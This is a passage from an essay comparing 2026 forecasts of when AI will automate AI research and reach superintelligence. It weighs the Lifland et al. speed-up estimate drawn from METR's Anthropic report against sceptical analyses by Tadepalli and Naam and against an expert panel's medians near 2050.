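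Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derived a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7 from METR's report by taking 80% of the extra 0.9 and adding it to 1. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

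The authors compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste improves at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of automated work continues its trend | late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three rows don't include further acceleration from automation. They give dates within about 18 months because AI already seems close to the goal and the recent pace is fast. As in Kwa's model, a near date for full automation doesn't require a curve that goes to infinity.

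The last row does include further acceleration, but it is the least secure. It uses only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, which the model had considered very unlikely. If the model is basically right, those runs show what usually follows such a speed-up. If the model is missing something, they may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. Requiring the runs also to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

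The 1.7 figure is also sensitive to its inputs. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.45. If AI's share stayed at 80% but the overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which METR would not have found surprising, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.24.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but he is more sceptical in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that twice the usual amount would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before.

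He also doubts the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report, which reached 12-fold in October. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The total effect of AI should be larger, because this figure leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it is still far below seven.

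Evidence on time horizons conflicts in a similar way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasters' extrapolations with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or less than two years of progress at the recent pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. This counts against forecasts that depend on time horizons more than against the November revision, which relied mainly on METR's estimate of the pace of progress.

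On the other side, Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

### Why an expert panel's medians are near 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, obtained much later dates. Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) presents an April and May 2026 survey on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

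Part of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. An Automated Coder needs to replace one occupation at one kind of company, and a Superhuman AI Researcher needs to replace one more. The panel's milestone requires AI to replace every office occupation, and the last one may lack good training data or depend on work that is hard to check. TED-AI is much closer to the panel's milestone, but it has to match top experts at only "virtually all" tasks, which allows a few exceptions.

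The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first.

The forecasts also differ in their conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out delays from regulation or a voluntary pause. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Its members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 since the summer of 2025, and another survey might give earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds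 that both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, superforecasters by more. This suggests that the medians may be somewhat late, but errors over 18 months are little help in correcting a forecast for 2050.

Different assumptions about acceleration could explain the rest of the gap. Suppose AI research is fully automated at the start of 2029, close to Kokotajlo's median in August, and at the old pace of progress AI would need another 20 years to master every office occupation. AI would reach that milestone in 2031 if automation made progress ten times as fast, in 2039 if it doubled the pace, and in 2049 if it made no difference outside AI research.

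METR's findings at Anthropic are relevant to when that period starts but hardly at all to how long it lasts. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence to take decades usually doubt the step from automated AI research to expertise in all other fields, where progress may depend on collecting data. A member of the panel could therefore accept every number in METR's report, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and still forecast superintelligence in 2050.
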